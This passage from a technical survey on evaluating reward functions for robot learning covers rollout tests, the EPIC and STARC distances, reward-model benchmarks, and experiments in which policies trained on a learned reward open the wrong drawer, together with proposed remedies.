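Researchers usually test a finished reward the way Chirra and colleagues judged each candidate function, by training a policy with it. If the trained robot folds the shirt, the reward passes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the "rollout method" and points out that it can pass a bad reward or fail a good one.

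A good reward fails the test if the learning algorithm can't maximise it. For example, the transport reward OOPS did far worse on a simulated humanoid when only the algorithm changed.

A bad reward can also pass a test based on how well the learner performs. Suppose people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The learner correctly goes to A until something blocks the way, and then it goes to C, the worst of the three. Gleave and colleagues also found a less obvious case in a simulated maze. Two policies trained alongside adversarial rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 by the true reward, about the same as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). When the team trained new policies from scratch on the finished adversarial rewards, the scores fell to −27.3 and −30.7, so the original policies' success was no evidence that the rewards were good.

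Many of the learners in earlier sections received a success signal in addition to the engineered reward. Their results show that the combination works, but isolating the effect of the engineered reward requires a comparison with learners that received only the success signal.

### Correlation with a hidden return

In a simulator, the true task reward often exists as code. Researchers can hide it from the learner, record rollouts and compute the correlation between the engineered and true returns.

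The answer depends on which rollouts are compared. If the bottle starts close to the mark in half of them and far away in the rest, both returns will tend to be higher for the close starts. The correlation can then be high even if the engineered reward ranks attempts from the same start at random. Gleave and colleagues show that when starting states vary, adding potential-based terms to two rewards can give the correlation almost any value, although such terms don't change the best policy. Comparing only rollouts with the same start avoids this problem.

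### Frame order

*Value-order correlation* is the correlation between the scores of all frames in a successful demonstration and the frames' positions in time. Computing it doesn't require the true reward.

Time and progress normally rise together in a successful demonstration, so the test can't distinguish them. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a clock that outputs the fraction of the video that has elapsed, whatever the video shows. The clock gets a perfect 1.000 on the test, but it would score a robot higher one second after dropping a cup than one second before.

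The test can't be applied to some sensible rewards. For example, the bottle formula gives 0 at every frame of its own demonstration, so its values have no order to correlate.

### Distances between reward functions

When the true reward is available as code, a designer can compare it with the engineered one without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether they agree, because doubling a reward changes its values but not how it ranks policies. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that a very small reward and its negative are almost equal numerically but rank policies in opposite orders.

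Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes the harmless differences before comparing. It first replaces each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. This cancels potential-based shaping. Raising the potential of s, for example, lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, and the formula subtracts one from the other. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

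D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

A learner that perfectly maximises the engineered reward loses at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ) in true return, where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K ≥ 1 measures how badly the chosen transitions underrepresent those of the two optimal policies. If the true reward is always 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so this bound is informative only when D is below 1/(8K). The distance is therefore more useful for comparing rewards than for guaranteeing a good policy.

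In the maze experiment, Gleave and colleagues measured EPIC distances from the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of both. They also built a reward called Mirage to defeat the test. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than the reward at the goal.

| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
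|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons of rollouts | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage almost matches the true reward on the expert's transitions, yet it trains a terrible policy. Imitation from observation starts with this kind of data, but agreement on the demonstrations is weak evidence for a reward, however precise the measurement.

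*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate, and proposes a distance that uses the environment's dynamics. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on their measure of worst-case loss. Their STARC distances give both for a known environment, and the bounds apply to any pair of policies, not just optimal ones. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance can give a lower bound for every environment, because all policies earn the same if actions have no effect. The two results are compatible because STARC depends on the dynamics and EPIC doesn't.

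EPIC is also hard to calculate exactly. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), its adjustment needs the reward for every transition, which is feasible only in small environments, so larger ones require sampling.

A real robot's task usually has no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards built in different ways and putting more trust in large groups that agree. This seems risky for engineered rewards, because different designs can leave out the same thing. In the earlier switch example, formulas that measure only position could agree with each other while ignoring the switch. Transport rewards don't fit these distances either, because the reward for one step can depend on what happens later.

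### Executions that look alike

For real tasks, researchers can instead use recordings whose outcomes people have labelled. The most informative recordings differ in whether the robot succeeded but otherwise look similar. The two attempts at folding cloth are one such pair. Yang and colleagues gave each model a point whenever its progress estimate reached a new high, then divided the failed attempt's total by the successful one's, so a lower ratio is better. The ratio was 0.50 for RARM, 0.84 for Robo-Dopamine, 0.88 for Robometer and 0.97 for GVL, which uses a general vision-language model to estimate progress. The scoring rule came from RARM itself, so the comparison may favour it.

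Liang and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, is much larger, with 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, using up to three cameras. Annotators marked when the robot achieved, failed at or lost a condition, and a program turned these marks into a task-state score that can fall as well as rise. Four groups of videos test whether an evaluator responds to the task itself or to something that usually accompanies it.

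| Case | Example | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | Wiping with an empty gripper | A lower score than for a wipe that works |
| Wrong destination | Putting a product in the wrong basket | A lower score than for the right basket |
| Achievement later lost | Shelving a book, then knocking over the shelf | A fall in the score |
| Missing view | A wrist camera that doesn't show the inside of a drawer | A report that the evidence is insufficient |

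The team tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general vision-language models and one model that chooses between fixed answers. The main test checked whether an evaluator's score moved in the same direction as the task state over one-second steps in which the state changed. Of 17,381 such steps, 90% were rises, so an evaluator that always predicts a rise is usually right. The F1 score in the table therefore measures how well an evaluator detects falls. It combines the share of real falls that the evaluator detects with the share of its predicted falls that are real, and a perfect score is 1.

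| Evaluator | Frame order on successful videos | Agreement with the ranking of final outcomes | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole sequence | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

Among the models tested with one camera, GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest F1 for falls, and VLAC-Cut has the highest of the specialised models. Neither detects falls reliably. When the F1 scores for rises and falls are weighted equally, always answering "rising" scores higher than half of the 18 specialised models in this comparison.

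The same models do better at judging finished attempts. In 28 tasks where the robot completed more in some attempts than in others, the attempt to which GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. RoboReward almost never detects a fall, but 93% of the attempts in its top tenth were fully complete, compared with 47% of all attempts. A model can therefore be good at choosing recordings even if it is bad at supplying a reward for every step.

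Results also varied across the four cases:

- **Motion without effect and wrong destinations.** Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed attempts scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for one version of VLAC. Wrong destinations were the hardest case for step-by-step scores, and no specialised model detected more than half of the falls that followed a wrong placement.
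- **Lost achievements.** Robometer detected 55% of these falls, a version of Robo-Dopamine 68%, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. The benchmark has only 66 such falls, from seven attempts, so these figures are rough.
- **Missing views.** Hiding the important evidence worsened the results of 24 of the 26 evaluators in this comparison. None of the models could report that it lacked evidence. In 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general models still predicted progress on 55–99% of steps when they compared two frames at a time.

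Step-by-step scores tend to follow elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. Liang and colleagues checked this on 131 attempts in which the robot lost progress or didn't finish. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score correlated better with elapsed time than with the task state on most of these attempts. But the typical gap between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator, so the tendency looks small by this measure. The evaluators' poor detection of falls is stronger evidence of a problem.

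### How far this applies to hand-designed rewards

None of the 27 evaluators received a demonstration to compare with the robot's attempt. Several were trained on demonstrations, and some, including Robometer and RynnValue, used time in the recordings as a training label. The closest methods in this reference, such as RARM, TimeRewarder, Rank2Reward, SARM and Dream2Reward, appear in the survey but were not tested. The error rates therefore don't carry over to hand-designed rewards.

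The four cases do carry over, and a designer can often predict the result from the formula:

| Case | A design that would probably miss it | A design that would probably catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | Match the demonstrator's joint angles | Track the object |
| Wrong destination | Follow the recorded path after the target has moved | Measure the distance to the current target |
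| Achievement later lost | Reward only new highs in progress | Reward rises in progress and penalise falls |
| Missing view | Compare camera images without checking confidence | Withhold reward when the object is out of sight |

The results are most relevant to rewards that treat time as progress, because many of the tested models make the same assumption. This assumption is harder to apply to failures because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a spilled liquid or a dropped object may not correspond to any stage of a successful demonstration. A formula that measures the bottle's actual distance from its mark avoids this problem, but it can still leave out whether the bottle is upright.

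### Rankings by people

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared reward models with human judgement on real-robot recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. They tested ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL (run with GPT-5). For each pair of attempts at the same task from similar starts, they checked whether each model gave a higher total reward to the attempt with the higher human score.

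The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement fell to the low to mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to 52–62% for using tools. In a separate recording, a robot had to lift a lid without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' rewards kept rising.

Tian and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of failures in the training data. Their choice to add up the reward at every step may also contribute, since using the change in score could produce a different ranking, as it did for ORCA and time warping.

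### Training against the reward

All these tests score existing recordings. *CriticHack* instead measures what happens when a policy trains to increase the score. Its main task is opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. The researchers trained some copies of one policy on Robometer's estimate of success and others on the simulator's measure of task completion. They then tested the policies from 512 starting conditions in simulation and in 120 trials per method on a real robot arm.

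| Policy | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer barely distinguished successes from failures that opened the wrong drawer. Judged by success rate alone, it would still appear to have worked, and it would have passed an ordinary test beforehand. Among the original policy's rollouts, it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure had opened the wrong drawer. The overall average hid this problem because more than four-fifths of the failures were easier to recognise.

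The control condition makes this strong evidence about the reward, because the policies had the same starting point, learning algorithm and amount of practice. RoboReward produced a similar increase in wrong-drawer failures. However, the evidence covers only two tasks, and both rewards came from learned models.

### Why a good ranking isn't enough

A reward can rank successes above failures almost perfectly and still lead a learner to fail. Suppose a reward ranks 500 successes and 500 failures correctly, except that one failure scores above everything else. A random success still outscores a random failure 99.8% of the time. But if a learner can repeat that one failure, it earns the highest return by doing so, and with enough practice it may do nothing else.

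*CriticHack* uses a standard result to describe less extreme optimisation. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy. The best distribution over rollouts τ is then

p(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β),

where p₀ is the original distribution and r(τ) is the score of the whole rollout. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. At first, a type of behaviour becomes more common if its average score is above the average of all rollouts. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

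In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. This implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every rollout received the average score for its type, the formula would give these shares:

| Outcome | Score | Before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 61% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 37% |
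| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 2% |

Robometer scores the right drawer 0.03 higher than the wrong one, but both become more common as low-scoring failures become rarer. In this simplified version, still stronger optimisation would eventually favour success because of that 0.03 difference. Real scores vary within each type of outcome, so the result of strong optimisation depends on which type has the highest scores. In a restricted version of the experiment, wrong-drawer failures had the highest scores, and success fell in both runs with one of the learning algorithms.

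The same algebra applies to a hand-designed return. *DeepMimic*'s backward hop was much like the wrong drawer, since it scored only slightly below the real backflip and probably well above a typical early attempt.

The formula can only change how often the original policy's rollouts occur. Training also creates new behaviour, which a test on old rollouts doesn't score. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend matching the test to how the reward will be used. Choosing among ten finished recordings puts little pressure on a reward because it can't create new behaviour, whereas training a policy with the reward at every step puts far more pressure on it.

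### Remedies

Failed examples help most when they resemble the failures that matter. Tian and colleagues gave GVL written descriptions of typical failures and found little benefit. Adding videos improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step scores for the failed attempts improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar failures. VLAC-Cut learned from recordings that included failures and recoveries, but it still missed most of the cases in Liang and colleagues' benchmark where an achievement was lost. Designers can use failures to test a hand-designed reward. For example, a recording of a robot that pauses at the switch without pressing it would expose the missing feature before any training.

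Tian and colleagues object to measuring the reward's uncertainty instead of collecting failures, because successful recordings alone make it very hard to estimate how often a reward will accept a failure. RARM's gate withholds reward from poor matches, but it can't reject a failure that matches the recording well.

A sparse success check works if it is accurate and independent of the flawed reward. Training on the simulator's completion measure raised success without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. Robometer has its own success detector, but in one set of drawer rollouts it accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of successes. Training with the developers' recommended recipe, which uses this detector to end episodes, still raised wrong-drawer failures by 11 points. Even an accurate check covers only what its designer included, so a robot that opens the right drawer and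 also pulls out another one passes if the check covers only the right drawer.

*CriticHack* proposes checking the reward before training by running the original policy, having a person or simulator label the outcomes, and comparing the average reward for each kind of outcome. If a kind of failure scores above the rollouts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. This rule was right in all nine of the paper's studies, including seven where the prediction was made before training. In a cube-stacking task, the rule predicted more failures in one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer raised the share of stacks with the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two.

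The review needs 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 in one training run, so a person could label them. It seems at least as practical for an engineered reward, whose terms the designer can then correct. But the review works only if the original policy produces the relevant kind of failure and the reviewer notices it. A backward hop that appears only late in training would not be in the reviewed rollouts, so someone should also watch rollouts as training continues.

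When the review finds a problem, the fix can target it. In simulation, *CriticHack* returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new images, so opening the wrong drawer earned no extra reward. Policies trained this way did about as well as those trained on task completion, in simulation and on the real arm. A cruder rule, which gave no reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

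Stopping early is the weakest of these remedies. It can help if true success rises and then falls, provided that someone measures it and can see the turning point. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, but success was increasing too, so stopping earlier would have reduced both.
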